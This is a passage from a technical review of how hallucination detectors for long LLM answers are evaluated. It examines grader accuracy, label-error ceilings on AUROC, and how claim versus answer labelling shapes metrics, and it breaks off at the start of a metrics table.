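The last step matters less for detectors that score each claim, because they need no combined score, but it matters a great deal when a whole sentence gets one label. *DeepFact* (2026), which checks long research reports written by AI systems, labels an entire sentence inconclusive or contradicted if any part of it is.

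### Four graders compared

FActScore, the grader introduced by Min and colleagues, takes its evidence only from Wikipedia. Its method for extracting facts was designed for biographies and does not work well on other subjects.

SAFE covers more topics. It rewrites each fact to stand alone, drops the irrelevant ones and sends several queries to a web search engine. VeriScore avoids the separate rewriting step by using the surrounding sentences when it extracts claims, then compares each claim with ten search results.

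Obeso and colleagues use entity labelling, in which Claude 4 Sonnet labels details directly in the original text, so nothing has to be rewritten. Each entity must match the text word for word, which guards against details that Claude itself invents. In one example, Claude flagged an investment in Facebook by Accel Partners, a firm the answer never mentioned.

| Grader | What it labels | Evidence | Agreement with people |
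|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | Every short fact | Wikipedia | 70%, against the majority of three annotators |
| SAFE (2024) | Relevant facts, rewritten to stand alone | Web search, five queries per fact | 84%, against the majority of three annotators |
| VeriScore (2024) | Claims it considers checkable | Web search, ten results per claim | 84%, on claims where two annotators agreed |
| Entity labelling (2025) | Names, dates, quantities and other details in place | Web search by Claude | 84%, against one annotator on 50 entities |

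The three figures of 84% come from different tests, so they do not show that the graders are equally good. Only the figures for FActScore and SAFE use the same annotators. Both come from *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), which attributes FActScore's low agreement mainly to its reliance on Wikipedia. The paper's annotators could search the whole internet, so they could confirm facts that Wikipedia leaves out.

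The same study introduced a grader, BAFE, which agreed with the annotators on 89% of facts. BAFE used one search query per fact and SAFE used five, so more searching does not necessarily give better labels. SAFE took about 28 minutes and cost $0.49 per response, while FActScore took well under a minute and cost about $0.02.

These costs have led researchers to look for shortcuts. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two of them. VeriFastScore uses a small model trained to extract and verify all the claims in roughly a single pass. FaStFact skips the search when a preliminary check yields high enough confidence. This saves money, but if the check is wrong with high confidence, FaStFact doesn't run the search that could correct the mistake.

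#### The same claims with different evidence

Amatya and colleagues measured how much the source of evidence matters by checking the same biography claims twice with the same verifier, once using web search and once using the subject's Wikipedia article. For Llama-3.1-8B without extra training, web search supported an average of 12.0 claims per biography and Wikipedia supported 5.5. The two sources gave the same verdict on 73% of claims, so changing only the source changed more than a quarter of the labels.

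Nearly all the claims that Wikipedia supported also had support on the web, but only two fifths of the web-supported claims had support in the Wikipedia article. The researchers searched each article by keyword in 25-word windows, so they may have missed some supporting passages. The remaining unsupported claims are presumably facts that the article doesn't contain. A grader that relies on Wikipedia will label many of them as hallucinations.

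Han and colleagues trained their probes on LongFact and tested them on biographies. The LongFact labels came from a grader that searches the web, and the biography labels came from FActScore. The researchers treated both sets of labels as correct without auditing them themselves. Some of the accuracy the probes lost between the two datasets may therefore be due to the change of grader rather than the change of subject.

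### Where VeriScore errs

Amatya and colleagues conducted the most informative recent audit of a long-form grader, VeriScore. They drew 300 claims, balanced between accepted and rejected, from answers by Llama-3.1-8B and five retrained versions of it. Two of the researchers labelled the claims separately, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts, and each had up to ten search results per claim.

VeriScore matched the two annotators on 84% of the claims where they agreed with each other. They agreed with it on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. So the search results supported about a third of the claims that VeriScore would label as hallucinations in a detector test.

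The untrained Llama-3.1-8B made about 28 claims per biography, of which VeriScore accepted 12 and rejected 16. If the audit's error rates applied here, roughly five or six of the rejected claims would actually have support. The rates may not carry over exactly, because the audit mixed biographies with other topics and its sample was deliberately balanced.

The true share is probably higher. The annotators could use only the search results they were given, so the audit tests VeriScore's verdicts but not its searches. If a fact is true but no search result mentions it, the annotators and VeriScore will both mark it unsupported, which the audit counts as agreement.

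### The audit of entity labels

Obeso and colleagues checked Claude's entity labels in two main ways. In one, a human annotator looked up 50 randomly chosen entities without seeing the labels and agreed with 84% of them. With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. This check also covers only the entities that Claude chose to label, so it can't reveal hallucinations that Claude overlooked.

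The test with planted errors, mentioned earlier, checks the labelling procedure against known mistakes. The researchers had a language model rewrite Wikipedia passages as conversation, then had a model insert false dates, quotations, numbers and other mistakes. The labelling procedure found 729 of the 904 errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities it extracted from unchanged text.

The appendix shows that these two error rates affect a detector test very differently. Claude gave the right label to all 729 passages it marked that contained a planted error. The 175 errors it missed had no usable mark. Since the researchers test detectors only on marked entities, a missed hallucination is left out of the test rather than counted as a "right" answer.

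Missed errors affect the probes' training. All text outside the marked entities counts as correct during training, so a probe is penalized for giving an overlooked hallucination a higher score. The researchers reduce this effect by giving tokens inside marked entities ten times the weight of other tokens.

False flags are therefore the more serious problem for testing, because they label true entities as hallucinations. By this audit's figures, nearly all the label errors in the test are false flags. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that labels on real answers are probably less accurate than the audit suggests. Facts from Wikipedia are easier to verify than most of what a model writes, and planted errors may be more obvious than natural ones. A few of the false flags may be real mistakes that the model introduced when it rewrote the passages, although the researchers saw no sign of this.

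The larger Claude Opus 4 also labelled 224 answers. The probes' AUROCs were only about 0.01 higher with its labels than with Claude 4 Sonnet's. This suggests that random labelling mistakes are not a serious problem, but it is weaker evidence against label bias, because two closely related models are likely to share biases.

### Rules that push labels in one direction

A grader can follow its instructions and still produce biased labels. Obeso and colleagues told Claude to be sceptical of very specific or obscure details and to choose "Insufficient Information" when it could not confirm one. They then counted every detail with that label as hallucinated. VeriScore has the same bias because it gives a true claim with no evidence the same label as a false one.

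The resulting errors fall mainly on obscure facts. A famous physicist's birthplace is easy to confirm, but a provincial architect's may appear in only one printed book. If a model gets both right, a grader might label only the architect's birthplace a hallucination.

Qin and colleagues count only contradicted claims as hallucinated, which biases the labels in the opposite direction. If a model invents an award for a minor poet, there may be no page that contradicts it. How their procedure treats such claims matters a great deal, because labeling them true hides fabrications and leaving them out removes the hardest cases from the test.

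Other instructions in the entity-labelling prompt favour the model under test. Claude had to look for clear fabrications and ignore small technicalities, so a slightly wrong figure may pass. It could also use its own knowledge alongside the sources it found, so an error that both Claude and the tested model have learned could pass too.

Grading needs a separate rule for refusals. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions in the test by Haas and colleagues and got 19.2% of all the questions right, so only about 16% of its responses contained a wrong answer. If a grader used only the labels "right" and "wrong" and counted refusals as wrong, 81% of the responses would count as hallucinations. In most of those, the model had properly declined to guess.

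Leaving refusals out gives cleaner labels but can distort a comparison between models. Amatya and colleagues re-tested a model on 500 SimpleQA questions and found that its score, which excludes refusals, rose from 2.0% to 5.7% after training with a method called KnowRL. But its correct answers fell from nine to two, and its refusals rose from 10% to 93%. That would leave only 35 answers for testing a detector.

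When a model refuses a long-form question, its response often contains no claims. Amatya and colleagues gave such responses a precision of zero, the same score as an answer in which every claim is false. For one retrained model that mostly gave one-word answers, excluding the responses without claims raised average precision from 0.10 to 0.78. Obeso and colleagues avoided much of this problem by removing explicit refusals from their biographies and from HealthBench.

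| Rule | Example | Direction of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Details without evidence count as hallucinated | Obeso and colleagues, VeriScore | Obscure true facts become hallucinations |
| Only contradicted claims count as hallucinated | Qin and colleagues | Obscure fabrications escape the label |
| Refusals count as wrong | Graders with only two labels | Replies without a false statement become hallucinations |
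| One doubtful part decides the whole sentence | *DeepFact* | True facts next to an error become hallucinations |
| Numbers must match the reference exactly | The original SimpleQA grader | Nearly exact answers become hallucinations |
| Small technicalities do not matter | Obeso and colleagues | Slightly wrong details pass as true |

Most of these rules make hallucinations look more common than they are, though none is unreasonable in itself. A medical chatbot, for example, should probably warn users about details that nobody can confirm.

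### How far people agree

Apart from the test with planted errors, these audits treat human judgement as the standard, but people often disagree about claims from long answers. The two annotators in the VeriScore audit were study authors who followed written rules and looked at the same evidence, yet they gave the same label to 78% of the claims they both judged. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.50, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

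VeriScore agreed with one annotator on 80% of claims and with the other on 75%. It disagreed with each annotator about as often as they disagreed with each other. Its agreement rises to 84% if we leave out the 58 claims on which the annotators disagreed, but those were probably the hardest to judge.

Disagreement at this level limits what an audit can show. If two equally careful people make independent mistakes and agree 78% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time, so even a perfect grader would match either one on only about 87% of claims. Obeso and colleagues report 84% agreement with a single annotator, so their labels could be more accurate than that figure suggests. Their planted errors are more informative about label accuracy because the researchers knew the right answers in advance.

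Annotators agree more in some settings. The three annotators in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* reached a kappa of 0.77, using a version of kappa for more than two people. They could search freely until they were satisfied, whereas the annotators in the VeriScore audit had to decide from a fixed set of search results. The two studies also used different claims, so it isn't clear how much of the difference in agreement comes from the freedom to search.

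Some sentences may have no right label. In *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024), six annotators judged whether sentences from long answers were factual, again to check VeriScore. In 25 of 120 cases they chose "unable to decide", an option meant for sentences that contain no claim. The agreement figure excludes these cases.

The lack of a reference may harm the labels more than an answer's length does. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used a grader that had a reference for each fact, and it matched a human annotator slightly more often on long answers than on short ones. However, those long answers covered only five requested facts, which makes them simpler than a full biography.

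Ambiguous examples can also change which system appears to be best. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) compared ten models that judge whether a given source supports a statement. After the researchers corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous examples, four models with similar scores changed places, and MiniCheck, a small specialised model, fell behind three larger models it had been ahead of. The models agreed with each other on 85.3% of the clear examples and 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

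Removing disputed claims in the same way would make the labels in a detector test more reliable, but it would probably also make the test easier, because claims that careful annotators disagree about are likely to be hard for a detector too. Reporting the detector's scores on agreed and disputed claims separately would avoid this trade-off, but it requires at least two human labels per claim.

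## How grading errors limit the score a detector can reach

Wrong labels lower even a flawless detector's score. How much they lower a detector's score depends on how common hallucinations are and on whether the detector tends to make the same mistakes as the grader.

### How wrong labels change AUROC

AUROC compares the two items in each pair, one that the grader labelled hallucinated and one that it labelled correct. Let *a* be the share of "hallucinated" labels that are mistaken, *b* the share of "correct" labels that are mistaken, and *A* the AUROC that the detector would get with perfect labels. Either label in a pair can be right or mistaken, which gives four kinds of pair.

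| "Hallucinated" label | "Correct" label | Share of pairs | Chance that the detector's order matches the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | *A* |
| Mistaken | Right | *a*(1 − *b*) | 0.5, because both items are really correct |
| Right | Mistaken | (1 − *a*)*b* | 0.5, because both items are really hallucinated |
| Mistaken | Mistaken | *ab* | 1 − *A*, because the labels are the wrong way round |

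Santilli and colleagues multiply the last two columns and add up the rows. The sum simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − *a* − *b*)(*A* − 0.5).

A detector that guesses still scores 0.5. Every other detector loses the same fraction, *a* + *b*, of its distance from 0.5, so a perfect detector scores 1 − (*a* + *b*)/2. In the earlier example with seven answers, one of the four "wrong" labels was mistaken, so *a* is 0.25, *b* is 0 and the formula gives 0.875. The score in the example was slightly lower, at 0.83, because the formula averages over all the answers the grader might have mislabelled, and the one it did mislabel had a low score.

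The derivation assumes, often wrongly, that the grader's errors are independent of the detector's scores among items with the same true label. This means that within both the correct and the hallucinated items, the detector gives mislabelled items the same distribution of scores as correctly labelled ones.

Santilli and colleagues use two terms in ways that can mislead. Their "TPR" is the share of "correct" labels that are right, or 1 − *b*. TPR normally means true positive rate, which here would be the share of correct items that the grader labels correct. The two can differ widely when hallucinations are rare or very common. The paper's main text also calls AUROC "unbiased" under independent errors, although its appendix shows that these errors pull scores towards 0.5. The ranking of detectors does stay unbiased under independent errors, as long as *a* + *b* is below 1.

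### Ceilings for two graders

Audits usually report the share of hallucinations a grader finds and the share of correct items it wrongly flags. To turn these rates into *a* and *b*, we also need the share of items that are hallucinated. Suppose 200 of 1,000 items are hallucinated, and a grader finds 97% of them and wrongly flags 3% of the correct items. It flags 194 hallucinated items and 24 correct ones, so 24 of its 218 "hallucinated" labels are mistaken and *a* is 11%. Only 6 of its 782 "correct" labels are mistaken, so *b* is 0.8%, and these two values give a ceiling of 0.94.

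In general, if the base rate is *p* and the grader finds a share *r* of hallucinations and wrongly flags a share *f* of correct items, then

*a* = (1 − *p*)*f* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

*b* = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The next table shows the ceilings these formulas give for the same grader and for one with the error rates from the planted-error audit by Obeso and colleagues. These ceilings are worked examples and don't appear in any of the studies.

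| Base rate | Ceiling with 97% found, 3% wrongly flagged | Ceiling with 80.6% found, 15.8% wrongly flagged | A true gap of 0.05, as measured with the second grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

The ceiling drops at low base rates because there are more correct items for the grader to flag by mistake. At a base rate of 10%, the second grader flags 81 real hallucinations and 142 correct items in every 1,000, so nearly two thirds of its "hallucinated" labels are wrong.

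The last column matters most when researchers compare detectors. At a base rate of 50%, a real difference of 0.05 shows up as 0.03, while the random variation between samples stays about the same. A study would therefore need roughly 2.4 times as many items to detect the difference as reliably as with perfect labels.

Label errors can lower measured recall at a 10% false positive rate even more. With the second grader and a base rate of 50%, about 19% of the items labelled correct are hallucinations that the grader missed. A perfect detector scores these above every truly correct item, so they count as false positives and use up the 10% allowance when the detector has flagged only about half of the hallucinations. Its measured recall would be about 45%.

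### An experiment with 15% wrong labels

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced errors into a test set's labels and measured the effect. Their benchmark, TRIVIA+, contains 3,224 answers from three language models, and 35% of the answers are hallucinated. The labels record whether an answer agrees with a supplied text, so the results provide little evidence about detecting errors of world knowledge, but wrong labels affect the scores in the same way for both tasks.

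The researchers changed 15% of the labels in three ways. The first flipped labels at random. The second replaced final labels with all the dissenting labels from one or more annotators, to simulate poorly trained annotators. The third replaced final labels with dissenting ones picked at random from all annotators. The last two concentrate the errors on answers that people found hard to judge.

A language model acting as a judge produced a fourth set of labels. Chen and colleagues state that all noise levels are 15%, but they report that the judge's labels are 74.9% accurate, so about 25% are wrong.

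The table shows each detector's measured accuracy, the share of answers where its verdict matches the label. In this experiment, the detectors that need training were trained on undamaged labels.

| Detector | Human labels | Random flips | Chosen annotators' dissent | Scattered dissent | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 0.749 | 0.664 | 0.724 | 0.707 | Not applicable |
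| Judge with three examples in its prompt | 0.738 | 0.656 | 0.716 | 0.684 | 0.930 |
| Judge with an optimised prompt | 0.718 | 0.648 | 0.699 | 0.670 | 0.913 |
| SelfCheckGPT (with Claude) | 0.757 | 0.578 | 0.710 | 0.692 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.727 | 0.605 | 0.716 | 0.665 | 0.685 |

Randomly flipping labels lowers the judge's accuracy about as much as theory predicts. If 15% of labels flip independently of the detector, an accuracy of 0.749 should fall to 0.67, and it measured 0.664. The two other versions of the judge also come within about 0.01 of the prediction. SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model lose much more accuracy. This is probably because Chen and colleagues chose these detectors' thresholds to maximise F1 on the test labels, so the thresholds changed along with the labels. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinations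 caught.

Grading errors lower the measured score less when they fall on hard answers. The judge's score drops by only 0.025 when the labels come from selected dissenting annotators. If exactly 15% of the test labels changed, the judge must have been right on about 58% of those answers under the original labels, compared with 75% overall. Many of its original mistakes therefore matched the new labels. Chen and colleagues also suggest that detectors make offsetting errors on hard answers.

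A detector that makes the same mistakes as the judge can score much higher when it is graded on the judge's labels. A version of the judge with three examples added to its prompt is 74% accurate on the human labels and 93% accurate on the original judge's labels. Most of the extra 19 points must come from the two versions making the same mistakes. SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model, which work differently, are no more accurate on the judge's labels than on the human labels. Their F1 scores rise, but this is weak evidence of bias because the judge labels more answers as hallucinated than the human annotators do, and a higher share of hallucinated labels tends to raise F1.

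Random flips also make detectors harder to tell apart. The five F1 scores range from 0.663 to 0.694 on the human labels but only from 0.607 to 0.620 after random flips, and the fine-tuned model moves from last to first. Independent errors should preserve the ranking on average, but with gaps this small, chance and the new thresholds can easily change it.

#### Wrong labels in training

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues corrupted the training labels and tested against the human labels. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643. The two prompted versions of the judge hardly changed because they use only a few labelled examples.

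The paper's introduction claims that errors tied to particular answers, unlike random ones, significantly harm detection. Its training results do not support this. Random flips gave the lowest F1, by a tiny margin, and the researchers report no significant difference between the kinds of error.

The human labels in both experiments are also imperfect. After training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and their agreement had a kappa of only 0.46. Combining several votes per answer must have removed many of the mistakes, but scores measured against the human labels are still estimates of the true scores.

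Neither experiment trains and tests a detector on the same flawed labels. Studies of long-form probes usually do exactly that.

### A reported score above the ceiling

Obeso and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.905 for their LoRA probe and 0.87 for their linear probe on LongFact answers from Llama-3.3-70B. Both scores are above the ceiling implied by the error rates from their own audit, which is at most 0.82 at any base rate. On LongFact++, the larger prompt set, the LoRA probe reaches 0.93.

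If the grader's errors are independent of the probe's scores, a score of 0.905 is possible only when *a* + *b* is at most 0.19, but the audited rates give at least 0.35. Either the audited rates do not describe the labels in the test, or the grader's errors are related to the probe's scores.

#### Missed hallucinations may not count

Part of the conflict comes from applying the audit's miss rate to the test. The test leaves out hallucinations that Claude does not mark, so if natural errors resemble the planted ones, *b* is close to zero and only false flags lower the ceiling.

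The ceiling then rises to 0.93 if half of the marked entities are actually hallucinated, but it is only 0.81 at 20% and 0.71 at 10%. For a perfect detector to score 0.905, at least 40% of the marked entities would have to be real hallucinations. Including false flags, about half of all marked entities would then have been labelled hallucinated by Claude. For a more realistic detector, with a true AUROC of 0.95, to reach the same score, Claude would have to have labelled about 65% of them hallucinated.

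Those shares seem high for a 70B model. Qin and colleagues found that searches contradicted only 9% of the LongFact claims from a smaller model, although their figure excludes details that nobody could verify. A large part of the conflict probably arises because missed hallucinations drop out of the test, but that may not explain all of it.

#### Planted errors may differ from natural ones

The audit may also overstate how often Claude errs on real answers. The 100 test passages contained about nine planted errors each, and Claude was instructed to judge each entity in the context of its sentence. A changed date could therefore make an unchanged name beside it look wrong, which would count as a false flag. If 30% of marked entities were hallucinated and Claude missed none of them, an actual false-flag rate of 8% instead of 15.8% would raise the ceiling from 0.87 to 0.92.

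But the difference between planted and natural errors could also lower the ceiling, because facts from outside Wikipedia are probably harder to check.

Chen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Their fine-tuned detector scored an AUROC of 0.999 on HaluEval, where a model was told to produce the hallucinations, but 0.871 and 0.777 on two sets of natural hallucinations. The untrained judge, which is closer to a grader, scored 0.815 on HaluEval and 0.825 and 0.766 on the natural sets. Artificial errors therefore seem to have a style that a trained detector can learn, but they are not clearly easier for an untrained judge to detect. These tests also supply the source text, whereas Claude had to find its own evidence.

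#### The probe may have learned the grader's mistakes

The formula's ceiling does not apply if the detector and the grader tend to make the same mistakes. Santilli and colleagues show that a detector's score is too high when the grader is more likely to pass answers that the detector rates as likely to be correct. In the extreme case, a probe that predicted every label, including the wrong ones, would score 1.

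A much weaker overlap between Claude's errors and the probe's would be enough here. Suppose 30% of marked entities are actually hallucinated, Claude wrongly flags 15.8% of the rest, and the probe's true AUROC is 0.95. If the errors were independent, the probe would rank a wrongly flagged true detail above a correctly labelled one 50% of the time and score 0.83. If it did so 78% of the time, it would score 0.905. This is plausible if the probe learned from Claude's labels to rate obscure details as more likely to be hallucinated.

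Detectors that aren't trained can also share the grader's errors, since perplexity and entropy may be higher for true but obscure details that Claude could not verify. Santilli and colleagues give a similar example for graders that count shared words, where a rare word in an answer can both raise the model's uncertainty and make a match with the reference less likely.

The scores from the study by Obeso and colleagues allow a rough check of whether label errors alone explain the lower scores on long answers. Independent label errors shrink the distance between every detector's score and 0.5 by the same fraction. If they were the only cause, all detectors would keep the same share of the distance they had on TriviaQA.

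| Detector | Share kept on LongFact, 70B model | Share kept on LongFact, 8B model | Share kept on HealthBench, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 66% | 65% | 46% |
| Token entropy | 62% | 55% | 43% |
| Semantic entropy | 69% | 53% | 34% |
| Linear probe | 82% | 85% | 83% |
| LoRA probe | 84% | 85% | 84% |

The shares differ widely, so independent label errors cannot be the whole explanation. For the 70B model on LongFact, the untrained scores keep 62% to 69%, close to the 65% that the audited rates predict at a base rate of 50%. The probes keep much more, as we would expect if wrong labels lowered the untrained scores and the probes avoided some of that loss by learning patterns in the grader's errors.

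However, the same pattern would appear if the labels were better than the audit suggests and uncertainty scores really worked less well on long answers. The HealthBench results do not settle the question either, because the same grader labelled the answers. The probes were not trained on HealthBench prompts, but anything they learned about the grader could still raise their scores.

The probes have learned more than the grader's mistakes. The LoRA probe for the 70B model also has the highest score on TriviaQA, where the grader has a reference answer. On a set of mathematics problems with known answers, it scores 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the best untrained method, although its training included no mathematics.

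The probes scored slightly higher with Claude Opus 4's labels, which suggests that they did not simply learn mistakes that only Sonnet makes. However, the two Claude models may share other mistakes.

The most likely explanation is that missed hallucinations drop out of the test, which raises the ceiling, and that some overlap between the probe's errors and Claude's accounts for the rest. The LoRA probe's score of 0.905 may therefore overstate how well it separates true from false details in long answers, though the existing data do not show by how much.

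#### What data would settle it

Obeso and colleagues have released their datasets, so a first check can use the existing labels to count what share of the marked entities Claude labelled as hallucinated in the LongFact test answers. If the share is well below half, dropped hallucinations cannot explain the score unless Claude's true rate of false flags is also lower than 15.8%.

A better check would have people relabel a random sample of the test entities without seeing Claude's labels or the probe's scores. Sampling separately from the entities Claude labelled hallucinated and those it labelled correct would allow *a* and *b* to be estimated directly. The new labels would also show whether the probe gives higher scores to true details that Claude wrongly flagged than to other true details, which would mean that the probe's errors overlap with Claude's.

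To find out whether training causes the overlap, researchers could train a second probe on the same answers with labels from an unrelated grader, then test both probes on the human labels. They should also test perplexity and entropy on the human labels, because those scores may overlap with the grader's errors without any training.

### Correcting a score for label errors

When *a* and *b* are known and the errors are independent, solving the formula for *A* gives a corrected score:

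true AUROC = 0.5 + (measured AUROC − 0.5) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

With the audited error rates and a base rate of 50%, the denominator is 0.65. The correction raises perplexity's score for the 70B model on LongFact from 0.71 to 0.82, but it raises the LoRA probe's score from 0.905 to 1.12, which is above the maximum possible score of 1.

A result above 1 can come from chance when the sample is small. Otherwise it means the error rates are wrong for this test or the errors are not independent. Rounding it down to 1 would hide the problem. A result below 1 does not confirm the assumptions either, because the 0.82 for perplexity depends on the same doubtful error rates as the 1.12 for the probe.

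The rates *a* and *b* must also be measured on the same kind of answers as the score. Even if a grader finds the same share of hallucinations in two test sets, *a* and *b* will differ between the sets if the base rates differ. Values from a balanced audit would usually correct a score from a set with few hallucinations too little.

#### How large an audit has to be

Small audits leave the correction for grading errors very uncertain. The human check by Obeso and colleagues found agreement on 42 of 50 entities, which is compatible with a true agreement rate from roughly 71% to 92%.

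If half of the labels are "hallucinated" and the annotator is always right, the ceiling equals the agreement rate. The ceiling could then be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.92, and the reported 0.905 is just below the top of that range. Perplexity's corrected score could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.99, so perplexity could be a mediocre detector or a nearly perfect one.

A single agreement figure is even less useful when the labels are unbalanced. Suppose a grader labels 20% of items as hallucinated and is wrong on 16% of all items. If all its errors are false flags, *a* is 80% and the ceiling is 0.60. If all its errors are missed hallucinations, *b* is 20% and the ceiling is 0.90.

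An audit should therefore report the two kinds of label separately and check enough of each. With error rates around 16%, checking about 200 items per label would estimate *a* and *b* to within 5 percentage points and the ceiling to within about 0.04. With 25 items per label, the ceiling would be uncertain by about 0.10 in either direction, which is more than the LoRA probe's drop from TriviaQA to LongFact. These figures assume that the items are independent, but entities from the same answer often share a topic and a source, so an audit that draws many entities from a few answers would need a larger sample.

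## How the number of claims and the share of errors set the scale

Testing detectors on long answers requires a rule for turning many checked claims into labels. The simplest rule is to label a whole answer hallucinated if any claim in it is wrong. Li and colleagues give each response a single label, which suits the trivia and multiple-choice questions in their benchmark. But if one wrong claim is enough, nearly every answer of several paragraphs will be labeled hallucinated.

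Suppose an answer has *n* claims, each wrong with probability *e*, and the errors are independent. All the claims are right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, so the answer contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*.

| Error rate per claim | Faulty answers, 1 claim | Faulty answers, 10 claims | Faulty answers, 30 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 79% |
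| 20% | 20% | 89% | 99.9% |

If each answer contains 30 claims and 20% of claims are wrong, 1,000 answers would include about one flawless answer, so a detector's AUROC would depend almost entirely on how it scored that answer. Labeling whole answers as flawless or faulty also hides progress in the model, because 96% of its answers would still be faulty if it halved its error rate to 10%.

### When errors cluster

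Errors in real answers are not independent. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that a model is much less likely to get the next fact right after a run of errors, and a model that knows little about a topic will probably get many details wrong. If the average error rate stays the same, differences between topics lower the share of answers that contain an error, because the errors are concentrated in fewer answers.

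If each answer contains 30 claims and each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, 79% of answers contain at least one error. With the same average error rate, that share falls to 60% if half of the answers cover obscure topics with an error rate of 9% and the other half cover familiar topics with a rate of 1%. It falls to 10% if all the errors are in one answer out of ten, where half the claims are wrong.

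A single label per answer is more useful when errors cluster this strongly, because a faulty answer then usually contains many errors. But the share of faulty answers isn't enough to tell how strongly errors cluster. A model that made errors in 3% of its claims, spread evenly, would also produce 60% faulty answers.

### How false flags add up

Grading errors accumulate in the same way. A grader that wrongly flags 3% of correct claims will flag at least one claim in 60% of flawless 30-claim answers. Obeso and colleagues measured a false-flag rate of 15.8% using planted errors, and at that rate the share of flawless answers flagged rises to 99%. This accumulation does not affect their own detector scores, because they label each entity separately.

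If each answer contains 30 claims and each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 21% of answers have no errors. A checker that catches every error but also wrongly flags 3% of correct claims, independently of one another, would label only 9% of answers "correct". If it wrongly flagged 15.8% of correct claims, it would label about one answer in 800 "correct", so a test of ordinary size might have no answers with that label.

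A detector that scores individual claims can raise too many false alarms when it has to give one warning per answer. If it flags an answer whenever any claim scores above a threshold, and that threshold wrongly flags 10% of correct claims, then 96% of flawless 30-claim answers trigger a warning, assuming the false alarms are independent. To warn about only 10% of these answers, the detector could wrongly flag just one correct claim in 285. Recall at a 10% false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the study reports whether that rate is for claims or answers.

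### Labelling claims, fractions and thresholds

Most studies of long answers label each claim or entity and pool the labels from all answers. This keeps the most detail, but answers with many claims count for more than answers with few, and a trivial detail counts as much as the main point.

Pooling can also give a high AUROC to a detector that cannot tell which claims in an answer are wrong. In the example with obscure and familiar topics, suppose a detector's score depends only on how obscure the topic is, so every claim in an answer gets the same score. The obscure half contains 90% of the errors but only 48% of the correct claims, so the detector has a pooled AUROC of 0.71 even though it does no better than guessing within any single answer. Researchers can check for this by calculating AUROC within each answer and averaging the results, although this works only for answers that contain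 both right and wrong claims.

Another option is to score each answer by the fraction of its claims that are supported. This separates a mostly true answer from a mostly false one, but it does not show which claims are wrong or how many. An answer with 9 of 10 claims supported and one with 27 of 30 both score 0.9, though the second contains three times as many errors.

AUROC needs two classes, so using it with fractions requires choosing a cut-off. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, choose one for a slightly more complicated score. They test 46 uncertainty scores on three older open-weight models, using the short-form task PreciseWikiQA and the long-form task LongWiki, both from *HalluLens*.

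The score for long answers, F1@32, is the harmonic mean of two numbers: the fraction of claims that are supported, and the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 1. For an answer with *m* claims, of which *s* ≤ 32 are supported, the score is 2*s*/(*m* + 32). Answers that score below 0.5 count as errors.

This rule rewards the number of claims as well as their accuracy. An answer with ten claims, all of them supported, scores 0.48 and counts as an error, while an answer with 64 claims, 40 of them unsupported, scores 0.50 and passes.

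Llama-2-13B was more accurate than Llama-2-7B, with an average of 42% of its claims supported, compared with 37%. Yet 86% of the larger model's answers counted as errors, compared with 74% of the smaller model's, mainly because the larger model made about 19 claims per answer and the smaller one about 35.

A detector of false statements should not flag a short, accurate answer, so this label puts it at a disadvantage. This may partly explain why semantic entropy averaged 0.68 on PreciseWikiQA but only 0.54 on LongWiki. AlignScore, a trained model that compares an answer with a reference text, also dropped from 0.81 to 0.67. It had the source Wikipedia page, so the label is a plausible cause of the low score, but AlignScore may simply work less well on long text.

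A cut-off also makes labels sensitive to the grader. Agnimo and colleagues replaced the Llama model that judged the claims with a Qwen model and kept the answers, claims and evidence the same. For Mistral-7B, only 72% of the long answers kept their label. The detectors' ranking hardly changed, with correlations above 0.9 in every comparison.

They attribute this stability to both judges ranking the answers similarly by quality. That explanation fits the two Llama models, where the correlation between the judges' scores was about 0.93, but it is much less convincing for Mistral-7B, where the correlation was only 0.43.

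### What guessing scores on each metric

A detector's score means little without the score an uninformed detector would get on the same test. This baseline is 0.5 for AUROC regardless of the share of hallucinated items, but for most other metrics it changes with that share.

If 98% of claims are correct, a detector that never flags anything is 98% accurate. When hallucinations are common, a detector that flags everything gets a high F1. Its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of claims that are hallucinated, so it scores 0.96 when that share is 93%.

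To calculate average precision, the tester goes down the detector's ranking from the top, notes at each real hallucination what share of the items so far are hallucinated, and averages these shares. An uninformed detector gets roughly the error rate. Papers often call this metric AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, but the result depends on how the area is calculated. Agnimo and colleagues point out that when the points of the curve are joined with straight lines, a detector that gives every item the same score gets (1 + error rate) / 2. With 2% errors, that detector would get 0.51 with straight lines and 0.02 with average precision.

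The next table shows how one hypothetical detector performs on three sets of 1,000 claims. Its AUROC is 0.85, and its scores for right and wrong claims follow normal distributions with equal variance. At a 10% false positive rate, it catches 57% of hallucinations. The number in brackets is what a detector with no information could achieve.

| Metric | 20 claims wrong | 500 claims wrong | 930 claims wrong |
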